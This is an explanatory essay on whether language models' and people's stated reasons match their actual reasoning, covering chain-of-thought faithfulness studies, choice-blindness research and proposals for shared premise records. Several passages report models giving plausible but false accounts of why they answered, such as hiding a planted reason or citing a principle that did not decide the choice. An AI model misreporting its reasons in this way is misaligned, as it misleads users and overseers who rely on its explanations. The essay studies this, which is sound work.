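# Stated and actual reasoning in human-AI analysis: making assumptions, evidence and intent explicit, and whether rationales can be believed

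## What it means for a rationale to reflect the reasoning behind it

A rationale is any statement of the reasons for a conclusion, whether it comes from a person or a machine, before the conclusion or after. Doctors write rationales in case notes, and judges write them in rulings. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, attach them to most of their longer answers. Someone who uses a model to help decide whether to sign the lease on a shop can read its rationale both as an argument, which may be good or bad, and as a report of how the model arrived at its recommendation, which may be true or false however good the argument is.

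### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, using strategies it learned in training that its developers mostly do not understand. Activations are the long lists of numbers the network produces between reading the input words and writing the output words, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that nobody can easily decode them.

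A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras, gets 13, adds the three sides and answers 30. Writing the steps out often improves the answer, because later tokens can build on the intermediate results. But later tokens can also draw directly on the question, through the activations computed there, so the model's design doesn't force it to compute the answer from the written steps.

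A self-explanation is a model's account, written for the user, of why it gave an answer. It often comes afterwards, in reply to a "why?", and need not match the chain of thought. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether the two match. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which includes Einstein more than 99% of the time. Then they inserted a sentence in the model's thinking text, phrased as its own thought, which ruled Einstein out because he was human and the writer hated humans. Across 50 such questions, the expected name still appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8% of those from two Qwen models. When asked why the name was missing, DeepSeek-R1 gave the planted reason 5% of the time, the larger Qwen model 18% and the smaller one 1%. The models usually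 gave a more acceptable reason, such as diversity of fields. With a milder planted reason, the figures rose to 35%, 71% and 14%, so the models may have left out the original reason partly because it was hateful.

The planted sentence was not the models' own, so the experiment shows that thinking text can steer an answer, not that it normally does. Still, the chain of thought and the self-explanation in the same conversation gave different reasons, and the self-explanation gave the wrong ones. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found a gap in the same direction without planting any thoughts. A keyword count over 12 open models picked up mentions of a cue in about 87.5% of thinking texts and 28.6% of answer texts. Some companies keep the thinking text private, so Hao and colleagues had to leave closed models out, and users of those models see only the answer text, which is less informative.

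### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers had been conflating. A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it matches the process that produced the conclusion.

Suppose a shopper picks up the kettle nearest the till and a friend asks why she chose that one. She reads the box and says that it has the longest guarantee. This is true, and a sensible reason to buy a kettle, but it is not why she chose it, because she had not looked at the box until the friend asked. She may also believe what she says, in which case nothing in her manner would show that her account is false. A sincere but false account of one's own reasons is called confabulation.

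Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that the worst case here may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. An unconvincing one would at least make the judge cautious.

Reading a rationale carefully cannot establish that it is faithful, because the reader is judging how convincing it is. Showing that people do better work with explanations than without them doesn't establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would score better, even though the highlights don't reflect how the system works. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*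 (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that comes closer to measuring faithfulness. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar questions.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly all of the computation, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". Barez and colleagues ask only that a rationale identify the factors that mattered causally and describe correctly how they combined. The old confusion persists all the same. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought that they surveyed, about 22% rested a method or a safety claim on the text being a true account of the model's computation. (Another language model did the sorting, from excerpts, so the figure is an estimate.)

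### Which comes first, the reasoning or the answer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, diagrammed the possible causal relationships between the question, the written reasoning and the answer. They call it reasoning when the question leads to the written reasoning, which then leads to the answer, as most readers assume. They call it explaining when the question leads to the answer, which then leads to the written reasoning.

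A reply to "why?" comes after the answer on the page. A chain of thought can also come after the answer, even though the answer is written last, because the model's activations may have settled on it before the model wrote the first step. The steps are then a post hoc rationale, one composed after the conclusion was fixed. The diagram for this case shows the question causing both the steps and the final answer, with no arrow between them, because the early answer is hidden. The remaining possibility is a mixture, in which the question affects the answer partly through the steps and partly directly. One would expect some mixture from the design of these models, since every token may depend on all earlier ones.

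A fluent transcript looks much the same in all these cases, but changing the steps or the question can help tell them apart. If the reasoning produces the answer, changing a step changes the answer, while adding a misleading remark to the question has no effect as long as the steps stay the same. If the answer comes first, the remark can change it, but garbling the steps does not. The steps and the answer will also occasionally contradict each other outright, which is the only sign of this order that a reader might notice without experimenting. In a mixture, both changes have some effect.

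Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, ran these interventions on a range of models. They measured the effect of the reasoning as E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z), where Z is the question, X the written steps and Y the accuracy of the answer. The term do(X) means that the experimenters set the steps themselves, in this case by randomising them. For the misleading remark they added a line suggesting a wrong answer and kept the steps fixed. Four of their results, as the percentage of correct answers:

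| Model and task | Untouched | Steps scrambled | Wrong answer suggested | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 3-digit multiplication | 81.6 | 4.0 | 84.8 | reasoning leads to answer |
| GPT-4, 9-digit addition | 99.8 | 99.4 | 82.6 | answer leads to reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1, 9-digit addition | 99.6 | 27.8 | 97.8 | mixture |
| GPT-4, school word problems | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 | neither matters |

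GPT-4 falls under opposite patterns on two kinds of arithmetic that a schoolchild would write out in much the same way, so it makes little sense to ask whether its reasoning is faithful without naming the task. The simple scheme leaves out the case in the bottom row, which Fu and colleagues take as a sign that the model has memorised the answer. Across all model-task pairs, the reasoning-first pattern held in 30% of cases for ordinary models and 63% for models trained to reason at length.

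These labels are cruder than they look. An arrow counts as missing when the effect fails a significance test, and every task had a single right answer, unlike the choice of a shop lease. Experimenters can also interfere with a model's reasoning in more than one way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning, which an experimenter can test by removing steps, from whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next. A model could answer correctly without its steps and still follow an error that someone planted in them.

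### Four failures that look alike

"Unfaithful" covers several different faults, and they do not all matter to the same people.

A rationale can leave out something that influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle question. A model might copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from, although every earlier step is correct. Hint tests check for this kind of omission by adding a cue to a question and seeing whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of the ways models mislead, also counts unmentioned assumptions and unacknowledged weaknesses in the argument as omissions.

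Stating a false influence is a different fault from omitting a real one, though the false influence often takes the omitted one's place. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car that continues straight kills four men and a car that swerves kills four women. The model chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes, so a principle against swerving did not decide its first choice.

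Other stated reasoning plays no part in producing the answer, like GPT-4's addition steps, which experimenters could scramble with almost no effect on its answers. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) has a related category, the spurious chain, for steps that look coherent but lack a real causal connection to the question or the answer. Sometimes the disconnect is visible in the text. In another illustration from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates a hypotenuse of 16, but then gets the perimeter right by adding up the sides using 13, a value that didn't come from the previous step.

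Finally, the reasoning may be valid but not used. The derivation correctly justifies the answer, but the model reached the answer another way, perhaps by recalling it. As with the previous fault, the answer does not depend on the text. Here, though, the reader can still use the derivation to confirm that the perimeter is 30 cm, however the model got that figure. The derivation does not help the reader predict what the model will do with the next triangle.

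*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) makes these distinctions exact using the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. The chain is sufficient if H(A | C) is low, meaning that the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer. It is complete if I(P; A | C) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the reasoning provides. It is necessary if changing C changes A. A chain that omits a hint the model used is incomplete. A valid derivation that the model did not use is sufficient but not necessary. A chain can also be necessary but incomplete, when the model uses its steps but something in the prompt that the chain leaves out also affects the answer.

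Only the last of the three properties requires an experiment by definition, but none is easy to measure. Jia and colleagues tried their measures on two models. When a hint had changed its answer, one model acknowledged the hint 89% of the time and the other 54%. One of the two measures of necessity ranked the models in the wrong order.

### Why it matters when a user corrects an assumption

An assumption is a claim that the reasoning relies on without establishing it. Suppose a model recommends signing a lease on a shop, and its rationale relies on the assumption that as many people will walk past the shop next year as last year. The user knows the council is about to close the road for six months and tells the model.

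If the model relied on its assumption about passing trade, correcting that assumption should change the recommendation unless other reasons are enough to support it. But the recommendation may have come from the user's first message, which described the shop as a dream come true. In that case, the model may accept the correction, rewrite the paragraph about passing trade and still recommend signing. If the model instead advises against the lease, the closed road may have changed its assessment, or the model may have reacted to the user sounding less keen. Whether the recommendation changes therefore doesn't show the user whether the model relied on the assumption.

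A premise can be "load-bearing" in two senses. In the first, the conclusion or recommended action would change if the premise were false, and a reader can look for such premises in the written argument. In the second, the model's own recommendation depends on the premise, which is a fact about the process that the text may misstate. Bao and colleagues replaced reasoning steps written by GPT-3.5, an older model, with correct ones. Accuracy rose from 74% to 100% on word problems and from 45% to 64% on multiplication, but on addition it went from 78% to 77%, which is no real change. A user who corrected the model's addition steps would have wasted the effort, and could not have known this from reading the steps. An influence that the rationale omits is worse, because the user never gets the chance to correct it.

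There are four serious views about what to do in this position. One is that person and model should keep a shared written record of purposes, premises, evidence and inferences that both can read and change, so that the work does not depend on anyone's account of their own thinking. Sceptics answer that rationales are stories composed after the conclusion, and that nobody should take them as evidence of how it was reached. A more trusting view is that rationales report part of the reasoning, with gaps and errors, and are still useful. The fourth view is that an argument's origin matters little, because a reader can check its premises and logic.

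## The view that people and models should keep a shared record of purposes, assumptions and evidence

Someone who asks a model about a shop lease can't see its computations, and the model has little information about her beyond what she typed. In *Rationalize*, Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026) propose that both record their purposes, assumptions and evidence in one structure that either can change. They object that in most systems a person asks, the AI answers, and the two never work on the reasoning together. A user who disagrees can reject the answer or argue in the chat, but she can't point to the part she disputes and expect only that part to change.

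### The older practices behind it

The headings for the structure come from Paul and Elder, two writers on critical thinking. In *The Elements of Reasoning and the Intellectual Standards* (1997), they hold that all reasoning has eight parts: a purpose, a question at issue, information, concepts, assumptions, inferences, implications and a point of view.

Some of these are easy to mix up. In the lease case, a count of last year's passers-by is information, while the belief that as many will pass next year is an assumption. The conclusion that the shop will make a profit is an inference. The user's need to give up her job to run it is an implication, and it may put her off even if every inference is sound. Paul and Elder advise students to distinguish their purpose from related ones. This matters here because someone can own a shop without earning a living from it. They also tell students to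 look for information that opposes their position and to identify the assumptions behind each inference. Paul's *Questions Using the Elements of Thought* phrases the elements as questions for people to ask themselves, such as "What am I taking for granted?"

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the issue-based information system (IBIS) in 1970 for groups working on planning problems. The group writes down issues (open questions), positions (possible answers), and arguments for and against each position. For example, "Can the shop afford the rent?" is an issue, "Yes, if it opens on Sundays" is a position, and the cost of Sunday staff is an argument against it. Rejected positions stay in the record with the arguments against them, so nobody has to rediscover those arguments later. Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, regards his proposal as compatible with this tradition, but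 he wants the record to control what happens next as well as document why a group decided as it did.

Intelligence analysts have an exercise specifically for examining assumptions, called the key assumptions check. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends structured techniques because analysts' information is incomplete and ambiguous and the human mind has limits. The *Red Team Handbook*, from the US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), sets out the steps of the check. Analysts first write their current conclusion where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. For each premise, they ask why it must be true, how confident they are in it, whether it could have been true in the past but false now, and how the conclusion would change if it were wrong. Finally, they strike out the premises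 the conclusion doesn't need.

If the analysts can't tell which of the remaining assumptions to examine first, they number them and draw a line between any two where one influences or requires the other. They start with the assumption that has the most lines, and settle ties with an anonymous vote. Suppose the shopkeeper is left with four assumptions: that passing trade will hold up, that the landlord won't raise the rent, that takings will cover the rent, and that the bank will renew her loan. The third has a line to each of the others, so she would start there. This method is crude, because an assumption with a single line can still put the shop out of business, and the number of lines doesn't indicate how likely an assumption is to be false.

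Assumptions are also hard to record. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, interviewed 22 people who work with machine learning and found that they recorded assumptions "nebulously". The researchers recommend treating an assumption as a premise in an argument and asking what conclusion it is meant to support. They also point out that the assumptions an argument needs may differ from the ones its author used. The key assumptions check looks for those the argument needs, so it can produce a complete and useful list that doesn't show what anyone was thinking.

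### Eight elements, two parties

Dasgupta and colleagues add the idea that the model should fill in the eight elements too. They mention an analyst who wants to understand a spike in defect rates. Everything in the table except the spike is invented for illustration, including the mug factory.

| Element | The analyst writes | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fix the problem before a large order ships in April | Rank possible causes by how well they fit the records |
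| Question at issue | Why did rejected mugs go from 2% to 5% in March? | Which recorded change came just before the rise? |
| Information | Inspection log, customer complaints | Inspection log, delivery dates, shift rotas |
| Concepts | A defect is a flaw that a customer would notice | A defect is any mug that inspection rejects |
| Assumptions | The kilns are working normally | Inspection was as strict in March as in February |
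| Inferences | None yet, but the new night shift looks suspicious | The new clay is to blame, since the rise began the week it arrived |
| Implications | If it is the night shift, retrain them by April | Go back to the old clay, which costs 8% more |
| Point of view | A production manager who has to ship on time | The reject rate only, with no particular person in mind |

The analyst knows that the factory installed a new inspection camera on 1 March, which none of the model's files mention. If the camera catches scratches that the inspectors used to miss, the mugs may be no worse than before, and the case against the clay fails. In an ordinary chat, the model might have confidently recommended the old clay without stating its assumption about inspection. The analyst might have agreed, because nothing in the answer would have reminded them of the camera. The table also shows that the two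 have been using "defect" to mean different things, which explains why the analyst looked at complaints and the model didn't.

*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in medicine. It turns the eight elements into ten types of question for doctors and other professionals who use software recommendations. One type concerns what lies behind the data on a case. A patient's file might store earlier spinal operations as a plain number, without recording when they took place or on which part of the spine, though either could affect whether another operation would work. One of the two orthopaedic specialists consulted for the paper noted that it's difficult to base a question on data that the dataset doesn't contain. The camera is an example of such missing information. The model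 could not have listed it, and the analyst thought of it only because the model had written down an assumption that the camera contradicts.

Filling in all eight elements for every exchange would be tedious, so Dasgupta and colleagues choose which ones to emphasize based on the person's current role. They take four human roles from earlier work on data analysis and give each an AI partner.

At the start, the analyst is an Explorer and the model a Guide. The analyst may have only a feeling that quality is slipping, and the model suggests data and patterns to look at. Purpose, question and point of view are the elements that matter, because the analyst and the model have to agree on what is worth looking at. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an Explorer may want several things at once, such as new insights and less risk, while the Guide ranks suggestions by a narrower measure such as predicted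 relevance. They would require the Guide to show how it interpreted the Explorer's goal.

Once the question is clearly defined, the analyst becomes an Investigator and the model becomes an Informant, which gathers evidence and reports what it found. The focus shifts to information, inferences and implications. The model should show which data it used and what other interpretations are possible, and the analyst can mark a source as unreliable or ask for the worst case.

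In the Teacher–Student pair, the person corrects the concepts, assumptions and information in the model's understanding of the subject. For example, the analyst might tell the model that its concept of a defect is too broad. The roles can also reverse, with the model questioning the analyst's assumption that the kilns are fine.

When the factory has to decide whether to ship, the analyst acts as a Judge and the model as an Advocate, which presents evidence and options but leaves the decision to the analyst. Implications, assumptions and point of view matter most here, since people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how many scratched mugs a customer should have to accept. People may move back and forth between the four pairs in one session rather than going through them in order.

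Most chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Dasgupta and colleagues want feedback to name the element at fault. The comment "The assumption about inspection is wrong" is much more informative than a thumbs down, and it should lead the model to reconsider the inference about the clay and the plan to switch back, but not the purpose or the question. A log of such comments would also show over time whether an analyst and a model keep disagreeing about evidence or about goals.

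The weakness of this view is that it expects models to revise only the relevant part of their reasoning, an ability that Dasgupta and colleagues list among those researchers still have to build. Until models can do this, correcting the assumption may not change the recommendation, as with the lease.

Another difficulty with the model's column is that a model can't look up its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from how it is designed and trained, and write them down. Dasgupta and colleagues match assumptions to these biases, as part of their view that each element has a counterpart inside an AI system. The assumption "Inspection was as strict in March as in February" is instead a claim about a factory. The argument needs it and someone can check it, but it may or may not have played any part in how the model came to blame the clay.

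### Premises with a status

Jain writes about decisions where the goals are in dispute, the results arrive late and mistakes are hard to reverse. Code is easier to judge because a programmer can test whether it works. Without such a test, he argues, an assistant that readily agrees with its user is dangerous, because unstated assumptions become reasons for action without anyone examining them. He proposes premise governance, which keeps the premises in a lasting record outside the model and uses a program to enforce rules about them. The model can propose changes to the record, but only the program can finalise a consequential commitment.

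In his example, a physics teacher, Dr. Di, uses an assistant called Lev to write exercises on Newton's third law, which says that when two objects push on each other the forces are equal and opposite. Dr. Di sets a target of 80% on routine questions. A student called Ty reaches 85%, and Dr. Di prepares to move him on to harder material. In class, though, Ty can't explain why the forces are equal and opposite, and he is lost when the example changes from collisions to swimming.

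Lev shows Dr. Di a short extract from the record, which Jain calls a decision slice, instead of writing more drills. The extract gives the objective (understanding that Ty can use elsewhere), the premise for moving on ("drill score implies transfer"), its status (contested) and a test that would settle it. In the test, Ty has to teach the idea back and solve one slightly unfamiliar problem. The result shows that he can follow the procedures but can't justify them, so Dr. Di works on explanations before moving on.

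Every premise in the record is marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected. A new premise starts as a draft and becomes contested when something counts against it. It becomes committed only if the evidence meets a standard the expert has set and the premise doesn't conflict with constraints already agreed. Otherwise it may be rejected. The program lets an action go ahead only if every premise the action depends on is committed. The expert can override this, but the program then logs the risk. In the example, Dr. Di could still have moved Ty on because an exam was a week away, and the log would have shown that the decision relied on an untested premise.

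A discrepancy, in Jain's scheme, is a clash between what the record implies and what someone then observes or asserts. He distinguishes three types, each with its own repair:

- A teleological discrepancy concerns goals, constraints or priorities. The repair is to reframe, which means revising them.
- An epistemic discrepancy concerns beliefs about what causes what. The repair is to investigate, by running a test that would tell the competing beliefs apart.
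- A procedural discrepancy concerns evidence standards, roles or rules for deciding. The repair is to negotiate the rules.

Jain's own example suggests that choosing a repair is less mechanical than looking up which entry the new evidence contradicts, even though each premise has a type when it enters the record. He labels the physics case procedural because routine drills were the wrong evidence standard. But "drill score implies transfer" is also a belief about how students learn, and Lev proposes a test, which is the repair for an epistemic discrepancy. Jain also gives two accounts of when the premise becomes contested. In one, it is already contested when Lev presents the test, and in the other, only when Ty fails it. A teacher could work with either account, but a program that blocks actions according to status needs one rule.

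The program is also only as good as its list of premises and the links between them. If nobody had written down that drill scores imply understanding, the program would have let Ty move on once every premise in the record was committed.

### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that challenged every uncommitted premise would interrupt people too often. Jain proposes that it question a premise only if the action depends on that premise in the record, the recommended action would change if the premise were false, and the expected benefit of asking outweighs the disruption. He takes this from value-of-information theory, which goes back to Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s.

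Jain gives no figures, but invented ones show how the calculation works. Suppose Dr. Di thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Ty's drill score reflects real understanding. Plan A is to move him on, which pays 10 if the premise is true and −10 if it is false, because the class would have to go back and repair the damage. Plan B is to spend the week on explanations, which pays 2 either way. If Dr. Di acts now, plan A is worth

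0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

That beats plan B's 2, so Dr. Di would choose plan A and expect 4. With a reliable answer first, Dr. Di could choose plan A when the premise is true and plan B when it is false, which is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

The answer is therefore worth 7.6 − 4 = 3.6, and Dr. Di should run the test if the time and annoyance involved amount to less than that. We can get the same figure another way. The answer helps only when the premise is false, which happens 30% of the time, and it then improves Dr. Di's result from −10 to 2, a gain of 12 points, so it is worth 0.3 × 12 = 3.6.

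With the same payoffs and a probability of 0.95, the answer would be worth only 0.6, and a busy teacher might reasonably skip the test. If plan A's payoff were 3 instead of −10 when the premise was false, the answer would be worth nothing, because plan A would be better whatever the test showed. The record would still list the premise as one of the reasons for plan A.

The value of 3.6 also assumes that the answer is always right. If the test gives the right result 80% of the time, whether or not Ty understands, its value drops to 1.76. Below about 61% accuracy, the test is worthless, because Dr. Di would do better to stick with plan A whatever the result. Asking the model about its own reasons is likewise less valuable when its answers are unreliable. Asking why it recommended plan A takes almost no effort, but may not be worth even that if the reply is likely to be a post hoc rationale.

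A real teacher would also need a way to estimate the 0.7. The premises in Jain's record have statuses and evidence, but he does not explain how to turn these into probabilities. The calculation is probably most useful as a rough check on whether a question could change the decision, which people can often judge without numbers.

### Friction and invented reasons

Both *Rationalize* and premise governance are proposals, and neither paper reports a trial with users. Dasgupta and colleagues say that theirs is not a finished solution. Jain's lesson is a made-up scenario, and he offers predictions for others to test. He expects his kind of record to help people commit to a decision sooner without worse results, wrongly accept or override advice less often, and spend less time reopening settled questions than they would with assistants that simply answer. Fischer and colleagues showed their questions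 to medical and educational researchers, who liked them, but these were informal conversations, and the team did not test whether the questions improve decisions.

People may not bother to keep such a record. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) respond to this worry in *Position*, where they defend a related scheme in which each entry consists of a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and a note of who has checked it. In their example, a senior engineer confirms that a common way of handling database connections fails under heavy traffic. Six weeks later, a colleague runs into an exception and adds it to the entry. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should have to fill in forms, because software can draft entries from ordinary conversations for people to confirm. They add that one engineer's check can spare 99 others from repeating it, and that unimportant entries can be labelled "unvalidated".

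This would reduce the work, but it strengthens another objection, which is that the record can fill up with invented reasons if the model drafts the entries and a busy person clicks to confirm them. Suppose the user's phrase "dream come true" swayed the model towards the lease. When she asks it to complete the record, it produces a purpose, some evidence and four sensible assumptions, none of which influenced the recommendation. The record is as unfaithful as a paragraph of chat would have been, but it looks more rigorous.

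Jain responds to the objection that this structure is unnecessary because a model can already write a detailed justification on request. He replies that the problem is "persuasion vs. provenance". A free-text explanation may persuade people, but they can't audit it or change what happens next by editing it. In his record, they can see where each premise came from and what evidence supports it. If they change a premise, the program traces which actions depend on it and blocks any that are no longer supported by committed premises.

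This is a good reply for anything in the record. If the user rejects the premise about passing trade because of the road closure, the program will block the signing unless she overrides it, whether or not the model ever relied on that premise. Jain can tolerate a model that is wrong about its own reasons, as long as somebody checks the premises on their merits.

The objection is more serious for Dasgupta and colleagues. They say they want clearer access to what the system is trying to do, what information it relies on and what it assumes, rather than post hoc rationalisation. They leave it to machine learning researchers to build models that can provide this. Until such models exist, an analyst who reads the model's column as an account of its reasoning is trusting the kind of text that Barez and colleagues warn against. The column is still useful as a list of claims to check, which is how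 the analyst used it to catch the camera.

Jain's reply doesn't cover influences that are never recorded. The model wouldn't list "dream come true" as a premise, so the user can't contest it, but the phrase can also affect which premises the model proposes and how rigorously it suggests testing them. The program checks the status of the premises but doesn't derive the recommendation from them. If it did, the user's enthusiasm could affect the result only through the listed premises and payoffs, which she could at least see.

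## The view that rationales are composed after the fact

A shared record can hold only the influences that somebody writes down, and sceptics doubt that people or models can identify what influenced them. They think people explain a choice mostly by working out what would probably make someone choose that way, rather than by remembering, and then report the conclusion as though they had observed it. Psychologists tested this idea on people decades before anyone could ask a language model for its reasons.

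Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for their reasons, people fall back on theories about what usually causes that kind of choice, many of them learned from others. These theories are often right. A man who says he dislikes a stranger for hitting him gives the correct reason, but anyone who saw the punch would give the same one. If he says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes hadn't been there.

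### Detergent, stockings and a job applicant

In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the experimenters had chosen to steer a later answer. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean–moon" to be more likely to say "Tide", an American brand, when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected answer rose on average from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. Instead, they said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

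When the experimenters asked directly whether the pairs had affected them, about a third of the students said they probably had. But these answers bore little relation to the actual effects. For some words nobody reported an influence, while for another, more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

In the other experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before they decide. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly. They also say that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons,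 so their results can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

The best evidence that people were guessing comes from a study by Nisbett and Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read a long file on an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee over her interviewer's desk. The readers judged her on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who never saw the file guessed how details of that kind would affect such judgements. In the table, 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

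| Judgement | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades count, but the observers were just as accurate. On the other three judgements, both groups made much the same errors. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

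Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know some things about their own minds, which they call content. Someone considering a shop lease knows better than anyone that she wants the shop, that she is worried about the rent and that she keeps thinking about the bay window. Whether the window made her want the shop is a question about process, and she may have to guess the answer like everyone else. People can easily confuse content with process because they can often describe a step along the way. One acquaintance insisted that he knew how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but he couldn't say how he had remembered that.

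*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises Smith and Miller's (1978) objection that this evidence compares what individuals say with effects that appear only across groups. Suppose 100 students learn a word pair and 20 give the expected answer. About 10 would have given it anyway, and nobody can tell which 10. A student who says she answered "Tide" because her mother uses it may therefore be right. The job-applicant figures have a related weakness, because each correlation rests on group averages for only five details. Smith and Miller reanalysed that study and found evidence that people did have some access to their reasons.

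This objection is weaker against the stockings example, because the four pairs were identical and so a difference in quality could not have caused anyone's choice. Even so, a shopper may have felt that the last pair was softer and chosen it for that reason, without knowing that its position had produced the feeling. Her report would then be accurate but incomplete.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

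*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to test an individual's explanation of a choice. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The researchers call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness".

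Participants spotted only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they later said they had noticed are included. Even with dissimilar faces and unlimited time to choose, they immediately detected no more than 27%. Some participants praised a feature that only the swapped-in woman had. For example, one who had picked a blonde said he liked her dark hair, which cannot be a memory of why he chose her. But a few reasons fitted only the original face, such as admiring a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, which suggests that those participants remembered something of their real choice.

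Johansson told BPS, the British Psychological Society, that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. The same laboratory later swapped jams and teas that people had just tasted or smelled, and the participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues presented this research as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's. They analysed the wording more closely and found relatively few systematic differences, according to Šekrst and Geld. The similarity shows only that a listener can't tell true explanations from false ones. The 2005 paper raises the possibility that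 people also make up their reasons for real choices, but some of the ordinary explanations may well have been true.

Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) replied with a version of the experiment in which interviewers guided some participants through a description of their choice. The guided participants detected more of the swaps. Nisbett and Wilson had written that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate, and that coaching in introspection might help. The guided interviews therefore count against the claim that people have no access to their choices, but not against the claim that a quick, unaided answer to "why?" is unreliable. Also, a participant could notice a swap just by remembering which face she chose, and still be wrong about what had attracted her to it.

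### When people confabulate with confidence

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure a decision before asking people about it. Thirty people looked at an overlaid face and spiral and chose which to attend to. A program worked out their choice from electrical signals at the scalp. The screen then showed the item they had supposedly attended to, which matched the program's result on 75% of trials and contradicted it on the rest. On many trials, participants then said what they had really attended to and how confident they were.

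People's reports agreed with the program 71% of the time after matching feedback and 57% of the time after contradictory feedback. When the feedback was contradictory, high-confidence reports agreed with the program less often (46%) than low-confidence reports (66%), the reverse of the usual relationship. The confident errors tended to occur when the brain signals for the original choice were weak and erratic. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence with outside cues, and follow the cues when the internal evidence is poor.

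The program's mistakes probably inflate the number of confabulations. When participants were told what to attend to, the program identified the right item only about 78% of the time. If it mistakes the spiral for the face, the "false" feedback shows the spiral, which is correct, and a participant who confidently agrees is counted as confabulating. Rebouillat and colleagues checked practice trials and found that the signals were no weaker when the program made mistakes, which makes it less likely that such mistakes explain the main result.

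This view is milder than Nisbett and Wilson's because it gives internal evidence a role, but it still holds that people infer their reasons. If it extends to larger decisions, someone torn about a lease is especially likely to adopt a reason that a friend or a language model suggests, and later to believe it was always their own.

### Why a model may be in a worse position

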